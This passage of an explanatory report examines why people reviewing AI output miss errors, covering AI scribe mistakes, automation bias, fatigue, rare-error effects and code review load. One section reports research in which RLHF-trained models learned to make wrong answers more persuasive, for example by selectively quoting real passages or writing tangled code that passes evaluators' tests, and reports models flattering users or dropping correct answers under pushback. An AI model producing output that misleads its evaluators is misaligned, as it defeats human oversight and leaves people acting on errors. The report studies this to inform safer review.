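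The attending physicians also rated the AI versions as more complete. In Gartlehner's study of data extraction, the verified AI tables also had fewer gaps than the human work, but not clearly fewer false entries. At NYU, the false entries seem to have been somewhat worse.

Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reported that the AI summaries "contained more errors". That slightly overstates the data, because the attending physicians rated which summary was better and did not count errors. "No difference" could mean that both summaries had no errors or were equally flawed. The raters themselves had only ten minutes with each record, and two raters often scored the same pair differently. They did not rate the unedited drafts, so the study can't show what share of the AI's errors the residents removed.

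Small told Becker's that clinicians are prone to automation bias when they are busy. The residents did change less of the text in the AI summaries (31.5 percent) than in the physician-written ones (44.8 percent). But nobody told them which summaries came from AI, so they can't simply have been deferring to a machine. They may have guessed which ones did, or the AI's smooth prose may have seemed to need less correction.

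The attending physicians attributed many of the confabulations to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, older OpenAI models that could not process a whole record at once, so it worked from summaries of summaries and often got the order of events wrong. Small and colleagues note that newer models don't need this workaround. Repeating the study with a current model might well find fewer such errors.

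### Why a clinician can read past an error

The drafts from UC Davis and from Fox's three scribes show the kinds of errors a clinician has to catch. Neither study tested whether clinicians catch them when they sign the notes, so the explanations below are partly inference from the form of the errors.

To find an omission, a clinician has to compare the note with their memory of the consultation, perhaps after seeing several more patients. One of Fox's scribes repeatedly left out the diagnosis. In one case, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the draft included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. The advice makes sense to the clinician, who knows the diagnosis and may not notice that the next reader won't have it. Another scribe listed a prescription but left out the patient's answer to a question about allergies.

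Earlier audits found that 54 to 86 percent of errors were omissions, while Fox and colleagues found 23.1 percent. Their strict models rejected an omission if the missing fact was arguably unimportant or arguably present elsewhere in the note. A clinician who looks for a drug allergy in the allergy section might still consider it omitted if it appears only elsewhere. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4 percent of notes, close to the 18 percent that the UC Davis physicians reported.

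Reviewers can miss an invented detail because it is what they expect to read there. Two of Fox's scribes wrote up physical examinations after telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the draft included examination findings about a rash. Clinicians edit the assessment and plan most intensively, according to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, so they may give the examination section less attention. That would fit with the 15 examination errors that remained in the dictated notes.

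Other additions record something the clinician only planned or considered as already done. One scribe listed a heart tracing as done when the clinician had yet to arrange it, and in another draft it recorded a choice between two antibiotics as prescriptions for both. In a third case, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the draft said the thumb splint had been applied. Most clinicians would presumably spot a less subtle invention, in which one scribe filled in an inaudible patient name with "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

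A wrong dose or date can look normal in a note because a dose or date belongs there. One clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the draft gave 500 mg up to four times a day, which is half the dose but still a normal one. A patient recalled an HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, of about 7.7 percent, and the draft recorded 7.0. Another patient mentioned pain that had started "yesterday", and the scribe supplied the date August 9, 2026. A scribe in a real clinic could work out the date correctly, but a wrong date would look just as precise.

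Statements attributed to the wrong person may be the easiest errors to miss, because a clinician who checks only whether the subject came up in the consultation will remember that it did. At UC Davis, a scribe listed anxiety medication for a patient when the patient's spouse was the one taking it. Another draft presented a physician's comment about a side effect as the patient's. One of Fox's clinicians asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, and the scribe wrote that the clinician had given that advice during the visit.

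### How a signed error spreads

Once a clinician signs a note, other people treat it as a source. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), a letter that was not peer reviewed, says an error may then be copied into later notes, summarised in referrals, and used in medication lists, billing codes and disease registries. If a scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know the patient mentioned it. A wrong dose may be repeated in the next medication list.

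Copying is routine in hospitals. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Wrenn and colleagues, in which 54 to 78 percent of the text in successive notes was duplicated. For a rough idea of what that means for an error, suppose that every statement in a note has a chance *p* of reappearing in the next one and that nobody corrects it. In a long series of notes, the error will then appear in

*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p*/(1 − *p*)

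later notes on average. That is about 1.2 notes if *p* is 0.54 and 3.5 if *p* is 0.78. Correcting the original afterwards doesn't correct the copies.

AI tools also read the record. The NYU tool summarised every eligible note of more than 500 characters, then combined those summaries into daily ones and finally into an account of the whole stay. If a signed note wrongly listed diabetes, an accurate summary would list it too. A reviewer who did a proper support check on the summary would find diabetes in the note and approve the sentence. The clinician who saw the patient is the only person likely to have recognised the mistake, but had already signed the note.

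Some of the dictated notes in Zhou's study stayed unsigned for weeks or months, and in the meantime other staff could read them and any errors in them.

None of these studies measured how often such errors spread. Sorin and Klang call for research that follows errors from the visit through the draft and signed note to later referrals, orders and AI summaries. The little direct evidence is reassuring. Zhou and colleagues searched the later records of patients whose signed notes still had blanks, and found no sign that the gaps had carried over. But the next reader can see from a row of question marks that something is missing, and has no such cue when an oxycodone order omits "as needed".

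## Why do reviewers accept wrong output?

The Greek teachers who corrected only about half of the error in an obviously wrong grade had all the evidence in front of them and knew how to use it. In the 1990s, when computers were taking over much of the monitoring in aircraft cockpits, psychologists studied a similar question about why people with accurate instruments would go along with a computer that was wrong.

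Automation bias leads reviewers to make two kinds of mistakes. A commission error means following wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a clinician approves a wrong dose in an AI draft. An omission error means failing to notice a problem because the computer did not point it out, as when a clinician doesn't notice that the draft leaves out a drug allergy.

### An aid that was right 88 times in 100

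*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, details an experiment with this design. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required them to press a button.

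Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions on what to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
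| Missed, of the 6 events on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | n/a |
| Correct on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised the overall score by five points. But on the 12 events where it failed (the last row minus the first), students with the aid got only 5.6 right, compared with 11.8 for students without it. As with the AI explanations in the CSIRO experiment, the overall score doesn't show this harm because the aid was usually right.

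On average, the students guessed that the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. They still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, so a reviewer who says "I know AI makes mistakes" may be just as likely to approve one. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, Skitka explained the two kinds of error to some students in advance. These students followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 among students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid did not announce. The warning may not have helped with those events because the students had no instruction to check and no clue about when or where to look.

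### Looking less often

Complacency, which people often confuse with automation bias, means checking the underlying information less often than the risk of failure warrants. A lawyer who opens one cited case in twenty because the last hundred citations were fine may be complacent even if all twenty citations are correct. The lawyer makes a commission error only if one of the unchecked citations is wrong.

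Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. The review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both, but one can occur without the other. Some people look at information that contradicts the automated advice and follow the advice anyway, as if they had not taken in what they saw. So even if a log shows that a reviewer opened the source, the reviewer may not have compared it with the draft.

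Skitka tried to find out whether participants in the flight task more often failed to look at the gauges, or looked but trusted the computer over them. She gave people written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power plant. In each, a computer and the gauges indicated different actions, and the text stated how reliable each was. If people simply prefer machines, they should have favoured the computer even when the gauges were equally reliable.

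Participants in the nuclear scenario showed almost no overall preference for the computer over the gauges, averaging 0.04 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). They tended to choose the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that those who followed wrong instructions in the flight task had mostly failed to look for other evidence, rather than seen it and dismissed it.

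The inference is indirect, since someone reading a scenario doesn't have to handle a joystick or look for the gauge reading. But office review resembles the flight task more than it resembles the scenarios. The claim is on the page, while the evidence is in a PDF that the reviewer has to find and open, and neither is labeled with its reliability.

### How a draft shapes its own review

Reviewers usually read the draft before the source, so they already have an answer in mind when they check the evidence, whereas someone writing a summary reads the source before deciding what to say.

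A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that a supplied answer can strongly influence reviewers even when they can see the evidence themselves. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each alongside a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

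The rate at which people accept wrong answers varies. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent, the mistake led to unnecessary heart-rhythm or blood-thinning drugs. The clinicians presumably rejected many of the other wrong diagnoses, so reviewers can still catch errors when they are given an answer.

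The draft also determines what the reviewer thinks about. Someone who checks it line by line considers every sentence at least briefly, but won't think about a missing fact unless they already expect to find it. The students in the flight task had the same difficulty with events their aid did not announce, although their gauges showed the problem plainly.

Smooth writing removes another warning sign. When a junior colleague doesn't understand part of a contract, their summary of that part is often muddled, and an experienced reader knows to slow down there. A language model can misread a clause and still summarize it clearly. Fluency plausibly makes automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

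One real-world trial found no sign that physicians were adopting AI text wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with those of physicians who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in any of five areas, including diagnosis and treatment. But the comparison looked for systematic differences across all notes, so a physician who accepted an occasional mistake would hardly have affected the result.

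### A trial with physicians trained in AI

The clearest experiment on language models and automation bias ran in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 physicians to two groups of 22. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

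Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group's recommendations were unmodified. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. The physicians could ignore ChatGPT and use conventional resources, but about 70 percent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

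Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each answer came from. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

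The preprint's 95 percent confidence intervals are 8.3 to 19.7 points for the first difference and 10.0 to 26.6 points for the second. The adjusted differences are larger than the gaps between the averages because the statistical model accounts for other factors.

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice because they include three cases in which the advice was right. Suppose that both groups did equally well on those three cases, and that the three with flawed advice were neither harder nor easier. The physicians given flawed advice, who averaged 76.1 percent overall, would then have named the correct diagnosis first in about 62 percent of the flawed cases, since 62 and 90.5 average to about 76. They would have got 38 percent wrong, about four times the 9.5 percent in the comparison group. If the physicians who never consulted ChatGPT were unaffected, the error rate among those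 who did would be higher still.

All the physicians in the trial had AI training, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. They still made many errors after 20 hours of training. The age of GPT-4o doesn't matter much here, because the researchers inserted the errors deliberately to measure how physicians responded to them. A newer model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but that wouldn't change the errors physicians were shown.

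Diagnosing a patient with advice at hand is similar to checking an AI draft, but these physicians had to produce their own reasoning and could do so without opening the advice. A reviewer starts with a finished text and can complete the task without changing anything. That probably makes errors easier to accept, although a reviewer told to verify a draft may also be more suspicious than a physician who has asked for help. The trial is best read as evidence that wrong advice can mislead trained people. Its percentages don't measure how often reviewers catch errors in documents.

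Physicians also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians in the United States to work on similar written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians who accepted all of the model's answers would have come much closer to its score. Physicians can therefore trust a model's wrong answers too much and its right answers too little, and telling them to trust AI less would address only the first problem.

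### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whatever its source, so the effect may not be specific to machines. A physician who reads a colleague's confident but mistaken referral letter may be misled just as badly. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), aimed to measure automation bias, but nobody in the trial received the same advice from a person.

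The objection also applies to the older research. Skitka described automation bias as unique to settings with automated decisions, because students without the aid hardly ever missed the critical events. But those students had no helper, and a human co-pilot who called out most events but missed six might have made them just as inattentive. The scenario studies fit the objection, since people in them showed no special preference for the computer.

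To settle it, researchers would need to vary the source and the accuracy of the advice separately. They could give four groups of physicians the same texts: correct advice labelled as AI, flawed advice labelled as AI, and the same two versions labelled as a colleague's. If *A* and *H* are the average scores with AI and human labels, the part of the harm that is specific to machines is

(*A*<sub>correct</sub> − *A*<sub>flawed</sub>) − (*H*<sub>correct</sub> − *H*<sub>flawed</sub>).

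If flawed advice lowers scores by 14 points under both labels, the difference between them is zero and Zwaan and colleagues are right. The comparison group in the Pakistani trial had correct answers available, so the 14 points combine the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice. A fifth group with no advice would separate the two.

The experiment with Greek teachers comes closest to this design. Most of the shortfall appeared under both labels, and the AI label increased it slightly only when the proposed grade was too harsh. This suggests that any supplied answer has a large effect and that attributing it to a machine adds a small one, though grading an exercise is very different from diagnosing a patient.

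The dispute hardly matters when counting missed errors. A wrong dose that a physician approves is a residual error whether the physician deferred to a machine or would have believed anyone. But the dispute does matter for comparing AI with human work and for choosing what might help. If reviewers are equally lenient with a colleague's draft, switching to AI drafting does not change the detection rate, and the number of errors that get through depends on how many each drafter makes and how hard they are to spot. Concealing that a draft came from AI could weaken a bias about machines, but it would not reduce the influence of seeing an answer first.

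### Models trained on what people approve

Developers also use people's judgements to train language models, which can change the kinds of errors the models make.

The usual way to train a model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then adjust the first model to produce more answers with high predicted ratings. If people tend to approve of certain wrong answers, the training favours those too, even if nobody intended it and the model is not being deceptive.

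Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 60 right answers, 20 clumsily wrong ones and 20 convincingly wrong ones. Raters approve 90 percent of the right answers, 20 percent of the clumsy ones and 70 percent of the convincing ones. The approved set contains 54 right answers, 4 clumsy errors and 14 convincing ones. If a new model imitates that set, its error rate is 25 percent, down from the original model's 40 percent. But convincing errors rise from half of all errors to more than three quarters, so the same raters would catch only 41 percent of the new model's errors, compared with 55 percent of the original's.

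In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real evaluators. They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a short program to solve a problem. The researchers had the correct answers and thorough tests for the programs, so they could tell when an evaluator was wrong.

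Having people judge every answer during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used stand-ins for human approval. For the questions, they trained one reward model on people's assessments of arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly written a couple of simple tests.

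The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the model's answers to the questions and 10 students with Python experience to judge its programs. Evaluators had three minutes per question, with the passage available, or ten minutes per program, which they could run and test. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they generally earned more for correct judgements.

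| | Questions, assessed arguments | Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All judgements that were wrong, before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All judgements that were wrong, after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

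The first two rows cover only the items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison is fair. Evaluators caught 59, 53 and 70 percent of wrong outputs before the training and 35, 30 and 52 percent after it. After one version of the training, they misjudged 58.5 percent of the answers to questions, which is worse than chance.

The models hardly became more accurate, unlike those in the invented example, but people still approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their output. A developer who relied on approval would have thought the models were steadily improving.

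Evaluators caught fewer errors after RLHF because the errors had changed, not because the evaluators had become complacent. They used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Before RLHF, the model often invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented statistics were more persuasive. It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. A reviewer who checked such a quotation against the source would find it there, and would have to read more of the passage to see that it didn't settle the question.

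The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators depended more on their own tests. In one example, the new program passed 26.8 percent of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the old one, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. The old program was easier to follow and failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead of approval. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem and that further training does not inevitably produce it.

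The numbers are out of date, because the models had about seven billion parameters and were built on systems from 2023, far weaker than anything a law firm or hospital would choose in 2026. Rewarding a program for passing the two easiest tests also makes the result that followed more likely, although this reward matched the evaluators' judgements almost as closely as they matched one another's. Three minutes is a short time to check a claim against a long passage, and a reviewer with an hour might have caught many of the errors that these evaluators approved.

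*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 book, says the effect of RLHF is hard to characterise, but that the most compelling account is that it changes style. If training on human approval mostly improves presentation, it does so for wrong answers as well as right ones.

Raters also reward agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. It also cites 2025 work in which models went along with illogical medical requests up to 100 percent of the time, and several studies in which models changed their position when a user argued with them. A reviewer who doubts a figure therefore learns little by challenging the model, because it may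 abandon a correct figure as readily as a wrong one. And an answer that confirms what the reviewer already believed gives them no reason to open the source.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering, a fault users could see for themselves. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples by hand could miss subtler faults, because an error that convinces the evaluators may also convince the developers.

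## What do fatigue, volume and rare errors do to a full review?

People miss errors even when no training process has made them look convincing. Factory inspectors, for example, miss torn pieces of foil. Research on inspection and monitoring offers three explanations that could also apply to people who check AI output: reviewers tire, they stop expecting rare errors, and they have too little time. These problems need different remedies, since rest won't help someone who has seven seconds to check each fact.

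### "100 percent inspection" in factories

A manufacturing saying holds that 100 percent inspection is only 80 percent accurate. People often credit it to Joseph Juran, a founder of modern quality control, but the attribution is uncertain. The title of the quality-control forum thread *100% Inspection* has a question mark after his name, and the Lean Journey blog post *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate* attributes a figure of 87 percent to him instead.

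An error rate of 20 to 30 percent is better supported than either number. Judi See, who studies human error at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reviewed inspection research going back to the 1950s in *Visual inspection* (2012). Her *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014) summarises that review and reports that error rates in this range are common. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, takes the same range from a 1975 work by Drury and Fox. The popular 80 percent figure corresponds to the lowest error rate in the range.

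An error rate of 20 percent can include good items that inspectors reject as well as defects they miss, so it doesn't mean that they miss 20 percent of defects. Misses are the more common error, though. Error rates vary widely between tasks. Inspectors can make as few as one error in 1,000 very simple accept-or-reject decisions, but in tests that See and colleagues cite, inspectors using a penetrating liquid to reveal surface cracks detected only about half of them.

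In one study, See had experienced inspectors from nuclear weapons sites examine 100 foil tabs, at about a minute each. In the preliminary results, accuracy ranged from about 10 percent for some types of defect to 90 percent for others. Her earlier review had found that no defect was caught by every inspector and that detection varied over time.

Some industrial inspectors already review documents. At most calibration laboratories, a reviewer reads every certificate for a measuring instrument before it goes out. Quality Magazine calls such 100 percent review a myth and puts the baseline error rate for routine manual checks at 0.1 to 1 percent per action. At those rates, a reviewer who makes 50 independent checks on a certificate has a 5 to 39 percent chance of at least one slip. Far fewer certificates will go out wrong, because a slip does harm only when the value being checked is wrong.

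These slip rates are much lower than 20 to 30 percent, probably because comparing a printed value with a stated limit requires little searching. See and colleagues find that searching is the part of inspection most likely to fail. Someone checking a market report has to search for the evidence behind most sentences, so the higher range may be the better guide.

### Fatigue

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals during long watches. He had people watch a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. Their detection rate fell by roughly 10 percentage points after the first half hour, then changed little. Psychologists call this decline during a monitoring task the vigilance decrement. Most later laboratory studies have also found an early fall, though its size depends on the task.

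A modest fall in detection can leave many more errors in place. The lay readers in the CSIRO experiment caught about 74 percent of wrong answers when they had the full article. If tiredness cut that to 64 percent, they would miss 36 of every 100 wrong answers instead of 26, an increase of 38 percent.

A wrong figure stays on the page, unlike Mackworth's signals, which disappeared at once. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for X-rays, which remain in view until the reader moves on. A reviewer whose attention lapses can reread the paragraph if they notice the lapse. But See and colleagues warn that automation can turn an active search into passive supervision and make vigilance effects more pronounced. An analyst who used to write reports and now approves drafts has gone through a similar change.

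Applying the vigilance decrement to AI text is therefore an inference from other monitoring tasks. Biro and colleagues suspected that their physicians grew less alert over 18 messages, which would fit this inference, but with only four erroneous drafts they couldn't separate the effect of tiredness from the difficulty of each error.

The usual remedy is to work in shorter stretches. One recommended limit for continuous visual inspection, cited by See and colleagues, is two hours, which seems too long if most of the decline in performance occurs in the first half hour. Changing the order of work may also help. A reviewer who always starts at page one reads the appendix when most tired, and the appendix may be where the figures are.

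### Rare errors

Even rested searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects were much less accurate when tools seldom appeared. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the frequency of targets can raise the share missed from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, misses rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent.

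Experience doesn't remove the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30 percent of a set of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12 percent of the same cancers in a session where cancers were common. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher suggests that rarity may account for about half of the cancers missed in screening.

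Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for the extra misses. Sensitivity is how well people can tell a target from everything else. The criterion is how much evidence they want before they report one. If *H* is the share of errors that a reviewer flags, *F* is the share of correct statements that they flag by mistake, and *z* converts each share to a position on a standard bell curve, then

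sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and criterion = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

In this invented example, two reviewers each check 1,000 statements, 10 of which are wrong. They are equally good at telling correct statements from wrong ones, but one wants more evidence before flagging a statement.

| | Neutral criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Criterion | 0 | 0.76 |
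| Errors caught, out of 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Correct statements flagged, out of 990 | 99 | about 21 |
| All wrong decisions | 100 | about 24 |

The strict reviewer misses three times as many errors but makes about a quarter as many wrong decisions. When errors are rare, becoming stricter sensibly avoids wasting colleagues' time on false alarms, but it is a poor policy if a missed error could kill a patient.

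Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people adopted a much stricter criterion for reporting a target when targets were rare, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity did not change reliably, and professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. The average shift may be too high because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. More than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for the analysis.

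The criterion also shifted much more when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, because most of this feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Office reviewers seldom get such feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect for them. In a face-matching experiment that Caruso and colleagues cite, the prevalence effect appeared only with feedback, and comparing a claim with its source is arguably closer to matching faces than to spotting a knife in a suitcase.

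Without feedback, people may even broaden what they count as an error when real errors become rare. When experimenters asked people to sort items one at a time and made one category rarer, people began to put borderline items into it. A reviewer who has found no real errors for a week might similarly start to flag harmless wording, adding corrections to the log without catching anything important.

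Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people often see the target but answer too quickly, and would catch the mistake if they could change their last answer. But according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried forcing people to respond more slowly and it didn't help. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets on either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and the title of their paper gives a different main cause: *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, the effects of rarity and fatigue may overlap, because both would reduce attention.

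Wolfe's group raised detection by inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches of rare ones, but people then gave more false alarms. In laboratory inspection experiments, Embrey (1976) found that people could adjust their criterion to a changed defect rate during a session if he warned them about it.

### When the model improves

The prevalence effect could cancel the benefit of a better model. Suppose a batch of reports contains 100 errors and reviewers miss 20 percent of them, so 20 survive. If a better model makes only 50 errors, but reviewers miss 40 percent of them because errors are rarer, 20 still survive.

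The baggage experiment suggests a milder penalty. When targets became 50 times rarer, the miss rate rose fourfold, so the number of missed targets fell to 4/50, or 8 percent, of its former level. If the miss rate follows a power law between those two points, each halving of the error rate multiplies the miss rate by about 1.28. The number of surviving errors then falls by 36 percent, rather than the 50 percent a manager might expect.

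Reviewers may miss extremely rare errors at an even higher rate. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items in luggage. Players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The miss rate was about nine times as high for items that were roughly seven or more times as rare. The common group probably included items far more frequent than 1 percent, so these figures don't show that players missed as many rare items as common ones, but they leave that possible.

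The game also suggests that the frequency of each kind of error matters. Players frequently found illegal items but still missed the rare ones. Similarly, a reviewer who corrects citations every day may stay alert to bad citations but miss the one note in a thousand that drops "as needed" from a prescription.

All of this is a prediction for AI text, because the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled used medical images, simulated luggage, objects, shapes and letters. The predicted rise in misses also has a limit. A miss rate of 40 percent can double only once, to 80 percent, before it approaches 100. Once it is near 100 percent, any further drop in the model's errors must reduce the number that reach the client, even if reviewers catch almost none of them.

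In manufacturing, human detection becomes ineffective when only one item in a million is defective, according to See and colleagues. Factories with such low defect rates monitor the production process for changes that precede defects, such as a drift in the average size of a part, instead of relying on people to find them.

### The hours a real check takes

Even a rested reviewer may not have time to check everything. In the CSIRO experiment, lay readers who had the full article took 45.8 seconds per correct judgement. Suppose an AI tool produces 200 outputs a day, each with five facts to check. At that speed, checking all 1,000 facts would take 12.7 hours, longer than one person's working day.

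If a reviewer has *T* seconds for *n* outputs with *k* facts each, and checking a fact takes *t* seconds, the largest share of the facts they can check is

*T* / (*nkt*).

Properly checking every fact in those 200 outputs would take 45,800 seconds. A reviewer with two hours has 7,200 seconds, enough for at most 16 percent of the facts. Spreading the time evenly would leave about seven seconds per fact. If the reviewer catches 74 percent of the errors in the facts they properly check, they will catch about 12 percent of all the errors that can only be found by checking a source, even if the review rate is 100 percent.

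The 46-second figure could be too high for a professional who knows the subject, or for a simple date. It could easily be too low for office work. Readers in the experiment already had the right article and used it for five answers, whereas a consultant may need several minutes just to find the source of one market figure.

Correcting a draft adds to the time spent checking it. A Dartmouth team compared AI-drafted replies with what clinicians wrote, using 146,000 patient-doctor conversations. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports the team's view that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. This is a plausible estimate, because the team measured how much text needed changing but hasn't yet timed the physicians. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, says colleagues save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages, but someone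 who has to change 75 percent of a draft might do better to start from scratch.

### Code review when output tripled

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of their reviews. A programmer submits a set of changes as a "pull request", and colleagues can comment on it or approve it before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer.

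Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume, while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Throughout the period, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment.

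Because the total tripled, the percentages alone don't show how the counts changed. The table converts them into approximate counts for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, assuming that the starting percentages applied then.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | about 150 |
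| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People at the company reviewed more code than before and wrote comments on more of it. But the amount of code that no person reviewed grew ninefold, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. AI reviewers filled part of the gap, covering 84 percent of pull requests by the end, up from about 19 percent.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly afterwards. It might have risen if reviewers had previously been catching many serious faults. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

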